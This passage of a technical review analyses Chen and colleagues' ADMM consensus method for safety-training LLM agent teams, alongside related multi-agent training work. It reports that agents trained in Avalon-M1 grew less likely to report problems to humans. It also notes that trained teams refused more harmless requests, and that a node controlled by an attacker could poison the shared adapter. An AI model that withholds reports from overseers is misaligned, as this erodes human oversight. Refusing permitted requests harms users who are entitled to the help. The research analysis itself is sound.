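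The reward is 0 or 1 and depends on the whole run. In reasoning tasks, every role earns 1 if the final answer is correct. In safety training, a role earns 1 on a harmful request if the final answer is safe and its own message is harmless. On an ordinary question, it earns 1 if the final answer is correct and its own message is not a refusal.

The preference loss comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each query, it pairs a message from a rewarded run with one from an unrewarded run. Let Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ be the amounts by which the adapter has raised the log-probabilities of the good and bad messages. The loss is

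−log σ(0.1 × (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. It starts at 0.69, since an untrained adapter changes nothing. If the adapter raises the log-probability of the good message by 5 and lowers that of the bad one by 5, the loss falls to 0.31. Queries whose runs all earned the same reward provide no pairs, so the method discards them.

Safety training used 380 harmful requests, plus 300 ordinary exam questions to stop the team from refusing everything. It ran for 20 rounds in the chain and 24 in the hierarchy.

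The averaging step uses ring all-reduce, in which the nodes form a ring and pass pieces of the vector around it, each adding its own numbers. Every node ends up with the exact average without a central computer, but the standard algorithm works only if every node takes part.

### Why freezing one matrix makes the average exact

A LoRA adapter adds the product BA to a weight matrix, where B and A are the adapter's two small matrices. If agents train both matrices, averaging the factors does not average the products. Suppose B and A are single numbers. Agent 1 has B = 1 and A = 1, and agent 2 has B = −1 and A = −1. Both products are 1, but both factors average to 0, so the combined adapter does nothing. This is the same failure as in the earlier example of two networks with opposite weights and identical behaviour.

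Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every agent the same fixed A. The average of B₁A and B₂A is then exactly the average of B₁ and B₂, multiplied by A. The agents also have less to send. For Qwen3-8B, the trainable factors contain about 22 million numbers, or 90 megabytes at four bytes each.

Freezing A limits what the adapter can learn. Each adapter has rank 16, so it responds to only 16 directions in the input to each weight matrix, and the agents cannot change which ones. *DeCAF* (2025), a method for training adapters without a central server, instead applies consensus to the product of the factors. If the agents' A matrices differ, the average of these products usually has too high a rank for an adapter of the same size to represent exactly. If the agents share A, one adapter can represent the average exactly, but it may not behave like an average of the agents' policies.

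### Results

The table gives the number of harmful answers to the 159 HarmBench requests when one agent is unsafe. "Separate training" means the agents never share their weights, and "averaging only" keeps the dual variables at zero.

| Team | Untrained | Separate training | Averaging only | Full ADMM | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, unsafe Solver | 68 (42.8%) | 66 (41.5%) | 67 (42.1%) | 40 (25.2%) | 41 (25.8%) |
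| Hierarchy, unsafe Synthesizer | 84 (52.8%) | 55 (34.6%) | 59 (37.1%) | 42 (26.4%) | 40 (25.2%) |

The fall from 68 to 40, or from 84 to 42, is too large to be explained by the choice of test requests. The match with centralised training is less certain. If the requests were a random sample, a count near 40 would have a standard error of about 5, so the two methods could still differ by ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues also tried a different classifier and found that it shifted comparisons by about five points, depending on the length of the answers. They report no repeated training runs, and they evaluated each configuration only once when studying where to place the unsafe agent.

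Results on other benchmarks were similar. With an unsafe Solver, ADMM reduced compliance with StrongReject requests from 92% to 54%, and centralised training reduced it to 55%. Centralised training was clearly better in the chain whose agents were all safe, reducing compliance from 82% to 43%, compared with 50% for ADMM.

Neither method made the hierarchy of safe agents much safer. With ADMM, harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 31 to 28, and compliance on StrongReject fell from 87% to 79%. After the same training, the hierarchy with an unsafe Synthesizer complied 44% of the time, so the team that was less safe at the start refused more. One possible reason is that the method learns only from queries with both good and bad outcomes, and a team that seldom gives answers judged harmful produces few such queries.

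Training also helped much less in a smaller chain. With three agents and an unsafe Solver, ADMM removed 5 harmful answers out of 64, and centralised training removed 8. In the four-agent chain, ADMM had removed 28 and centralised training 27.

Training made the teams refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, which has 250 safe questions that look dangerous, refusals rose from 16 to 26 in the chain with an unsafe Solver, and from 21 to 34 in the hierarchy with an unsafe Synthesizer. Centralised training raised them slightly more, to 28 and 38. A single untrained Qwen3-8B refused 32. Accuracy on mathematics questions changed by at most half a point.

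In the reasoning test, the trained chain averaged 75.6% across six benchmarks, compared with 75.9% for centralised training and 73.9% for the untrained chain. Each benchmark contributed at most 256 questions, so the gain of 1.7 points is about 26 questions out of 1,500, and the gap to centralised training is about five questions. The sampling error of each average is roughly one point. The differences are somewhat more reliable than that error suggests, because all the methods answered the same questions, but they are still weak evidence that any of the training improved reasoning.

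Chen and colleagues call the unsafe agent "compromised", but their experiment covers an easier case than an attack. The agent lacks refusals, but it follows the training procedure, and its adapter learns from the same rewards as the others. An attacker who controlled a node could send a harmful adapter into the average, and the method has no equivalent of the validator that screened contributions to Covenant-72B.

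### Why did the dual variables matter so much?

Averaging without dual variables gave almost no benefit in the chain, and in the hierarchy it did slightly worse than no communication. The bias of plain averaging does not predict this, because in the two-agent example averaging still gets most of the way to the joint optimum.

The details of the local step make the result more puzzling. Chen and colleagues start each local step at the target z − uᵢ instead of the agent's previous copy. If the 16 gradient steps then move agent i's copy by dᵢ, xᵢ + uᵢ equals z + dᵢ, so the new z is the old z plus the average movement, as in plain averaging. The new uᵢ is dᵢ minus the average movement. The dual variables therefore affect only where each agent starts. An agent that moved further than average in some direction starts the next round set back from the new z by the difference.

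If every local step ran to its minimum, this would be ordinary ADMM and would lead to the joint optimum. With a fixed number of steps, it generally does not. In the two-agent example, with ten steps of size 0.1 and the ρ of 0.03 that Chen and colleagues used for safety training, z settles at 3.74 instead of 3. Plain averaging with the same settings settles at 2.40, so the dual variables overcorrect and leave a slightly larger error. Starting each local step from the agent's previous copy would remove the error in this example, because that copy would stop moving only at a true minimum of the local problem.

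The neural network in this experiment was trained with Adam and may behave quite differently from the example's two quadratic costs. But the example shows that ADMM's guarantee alone cannot explain the experiment's success. Chen and colleagues tested each ablation with only one value of ρ and one number of local steps, so other settings might help averaging more.

### The gossip test

Chen and colleagues also replaced the exact average with gossip in a chain of eight agents. Each agent exchanged weights with its two neighbours in a ring for a set number of rounds before the next local step. Going from one gossip round to two reduced the share of harmful answers on HarmBench from 8.18% to 4.84%. Using 16 rounds made little further difference.

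The first figure is 13 of 159 requests. The second does not match a whole number of requests, since 7 would be 4.40% and 8 would be 5.03%, so it may be a misprint or come from a different set of requests. Either way, the improvement is about five answers, which could easily be chance.

Two rounds also leave the copies far from agreement. If each agent gave equal weight to its own copy and its neighbours', up to 80% of the disagreement on a ring of eight would remain after one round, 65% after two and 3% after 16. After training, the primal residual, which combines the disagreement of all eight agents, was 2.34 times the size of one agent's adapter with one round and 0.80 times with two. A typical agent therefore differed from its consensus value by about 83% of the adapter's size with one round and 28% with two. The team was still safe, which suggests that the roles did not need identical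 adapters.

### Does the method resolve the coupling?

In the consensus formulation, the Decider would adjust its own copy of the Solver's weights to get more useful messages, and the central step would then pass this adjustment on to the Solver. In the actual procedure, the Decider treats the Solver's message as fixed text, so it never changes that copy and the central step has no such adjustment to pass on.

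The Solver still learns how its messages affect the others, because its reward depends on the team's final answer. This is sound in principle, since if every agent trains with REINFORCE on the team's reward, each agent's update follows the gradient of the team's return given the others' current policies. No agent has to calculate how a change in one message alters the next. The information comes from the shared reward, which centralised training also uses.

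One remaining problem is that the preference loss compares messages that answered different inputs. Suppose the Verifier approved a correct solution in one run, and in another run missed an error in a different solution. Chen and colleagues score both reports as if they were replies to the solution in the successful run, so the bad report may score poorly only because it discusses a different solution. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid this. At each turn, it samples several replies from the same agent to the same history, compares only those, and continues the conversation from the best one.

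The other problem is that all the agents change at once. Each learns to respond to the messages its teammates sent before the update, but those messages change after it. In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse this shift for agents that update one after another. They prove a lower bound on how much the team improves, with a penalty for the change in what each agent reads. If the policies of all n agents may change by the same amount, the penalty is proportional to n when the team generates new conversations after each agent's update, and to n(n + 1)/2 when all the agents use conversations from the start of the round. For eight agents, these are 8 and 36.

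This theorem does not directly cover simultaneous updates, which Xie and colleagues describe as harder to control, but it suggests that the problem grows quickly with team size. Xie and colleagues' remedy, sampling again after every update, improved on single-agent and sequential training by 7.1% on average, but it requires n times as much sampling per round. Chen and colleagues sample at most once per round and sometimes reuse old conversations. They also generated their safety conversations with a hardened prompt that the team does not use after training, so the later agents may have learned from messages that differ from those they receive afterwards.

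### One adapter or four?

It is unclear whether the method produces a single adapter for the whole team. Chen and colleagues say the agents train local copies of a shared adapter, and that each round begins by deploying "the current consensus adapter". But their equations require agreement only between copies of the same role's weights, so the Solver's weights need not equal the Verifier's. The algorithm also returns a separate consensus variable for each agent.

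The two readings describe different methods. If the four roles share one adapter, the central step averages what they have learned, and they can differ only through their instructions. This is ordinary consensus training, and this reading fits the comparison with a central trainer that pools every role's data. It could also explain the extra refusals, since the change that teaches the unsafe agent to refuse would also affect the three safe agents.

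If each role has its own adapter, averaging would slow down the early roles without combining what different roles had learned. All four agents in the chain hold a copy of the Solver's weights, but only the Solver changes its copy, so the average would keep a quarter of the Solver's movement each round. The Decider is the only holder of its own weights, so it would keep all of its movement. The description in words and the comparison with centralised training make a single adapter more likely, but the equations support separate adapters.

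### Training the roles centrally

Central trainers can also give all the roles the same weights or give each role its own. Three groups compared these options using versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. Zhao and colleagues tested teams of two on games, planning, code and mathematics. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (*Dr. MAS*, 2026) tested a solver with a verifier, and a three-agent team that searches for documents. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, 2026) trained three kinds of team in 36 runs. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of their tests.

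| Source | Task | Model | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 59.0 | 61.1 |
| Feng and colleagues | Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Qwen3-1.7B | 20.9 | 24.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mathematics (OlympiadBench) | Qwen3-1.7B | 39.6 | 35.2 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Mathematics, three voters and an aggregator | Qwen3-1.7B | 46.5 | 50.9 |

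Neither separate nor shared weights are best for every task. Zhao and colleagues suggest that separate weights suit roles with distinct skills, such as writing code and writing tests, while shared weights suit roles that overlap. They also trained two specialised agents to plan a path on a grid. Swapping the agents' weights cut the success rate from 96% to 6%, which shows that they had learned roles that were not interchangeable. However, a single set of weights with two different prompts also reached 96% on this task.

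Both designs need extra care to train stably. When Feng and colleagues trained separate 7-billion-weight models on the search task with ordinary GRPO, accuracy was 28%, because the team learned never to call the search agent. Scoring each agent's attempts against that agent's own average raised accuracy to 44%. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, separate policies learned faster and usually peaked higher, but their accuracy could decline afterwards. Shared policies learned slowly because roles with short outputs had too much influence on the shared weights. After the roles were reweighted, shared policies learned as fast and peaked as high as separate ones, but their accuracy then declined in the same way.

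As a control, Zeng and colleagues also trained one model alone and gave it every role in the team. It matched or beat jointly trained teams in two of the three designs. In the third, a generator and evaluator with separate weights did better than the single model, because the evaluator learned when to send back unfinished answers and the generator learned to complete them. Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with a single model that had received the same safety training, so their results don't show that a team needs joint training to become safer.

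Joint training made a large difference in other cases. In Zhao and colleagues' path-planning task, agents that trained together succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 16% for agents that trained alone and then worked together.

One shared reward can be enough even for large teams. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-weight model to run organisations of up to nine agents: a chief executive and the specialists it hires. All the agents share one set of weights and learn from the same collective reward, with no estimate of what each contributed. After training, using eight specialists instead of a single agent raised the model's score on a test of olympiad proofs from 23.8% to 39.0%. Across benchmarks, a single agent that could write as much text recovered about four fifths of the gain, so much of it came from the extra computation. The organisations were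 about three times faster. *s³* (2026) also trains one shared policy, which is meant to work at team sizes that did not occur in training.

Collective rewards can have side effects that a refusal test does not detect. Zarov and colleagues found that their agents still refused almost all harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios the agents became less likely to report problems to humans as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this is because training never rewarded such reports, but they did not test this. Chen and colleagues measured harmful answers and refusals, but not whether one agent would report another.

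Other methods give each role its own reward. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) trains a searcher and an answer writer on one set of weights. The writer may decline to answer. The searcher earns a reward only if the documents it found are sufficient and the writer accepts them. The writer earns one for answering correctly from sufficient documents or for declining to answer from insufficient ones. Neither loses reward for the other's mistake, as can happen when every role is rewarded for the team's result. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the method averaged 47.2% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 45.6% for a single trained agent.

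Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, use a similar idea for safety. They train a conversation agent and a feedback agent as separate models. The conversation agent earns a reward only if its reply is neither unsafe nor an unnecessary refusal. The feedback agent's reward depends mainly on how much its advice improves the reply. Unsafe replies fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on one benchmark, and unnecessary refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on another. Unnecessary refusals rose in Chen and colleagues' teams, though from much lower rates and on a different test. Chen and colleagues also used exam questions as their harmless training examples, which give a team little practice with safe requests that sound dangerous.

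### Distributing the work without consensus

Training can also run on separate machines without an equality constraint. In *AgentJet*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) host each trainable model on its own server. Other machines run the team's conversations and send the results to the servers, so each model learns from the team's experience without exchanging weights with the others. AgentJet can instead train one shared policy for all the roles. *UnityMAS-O* (2026) describes MARTI, another training system, as combining central interaction between agents with distributed training of their policies.

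If every role has its own policy, the agents have no shared parameters to average and need to exchange only messages and rewards. Consensus training becomes useful when the roles should train one shared adapter but their owners cannot send training data to a common machine. Chen and colleagues' method keeps each agent's preference pairs and optimiser state on its own node. But each agent still reads the messages of earlier agents and needs to know whether the final answer succeeded, so companies that wanted to hide their agents' messages from one another would need further protection.
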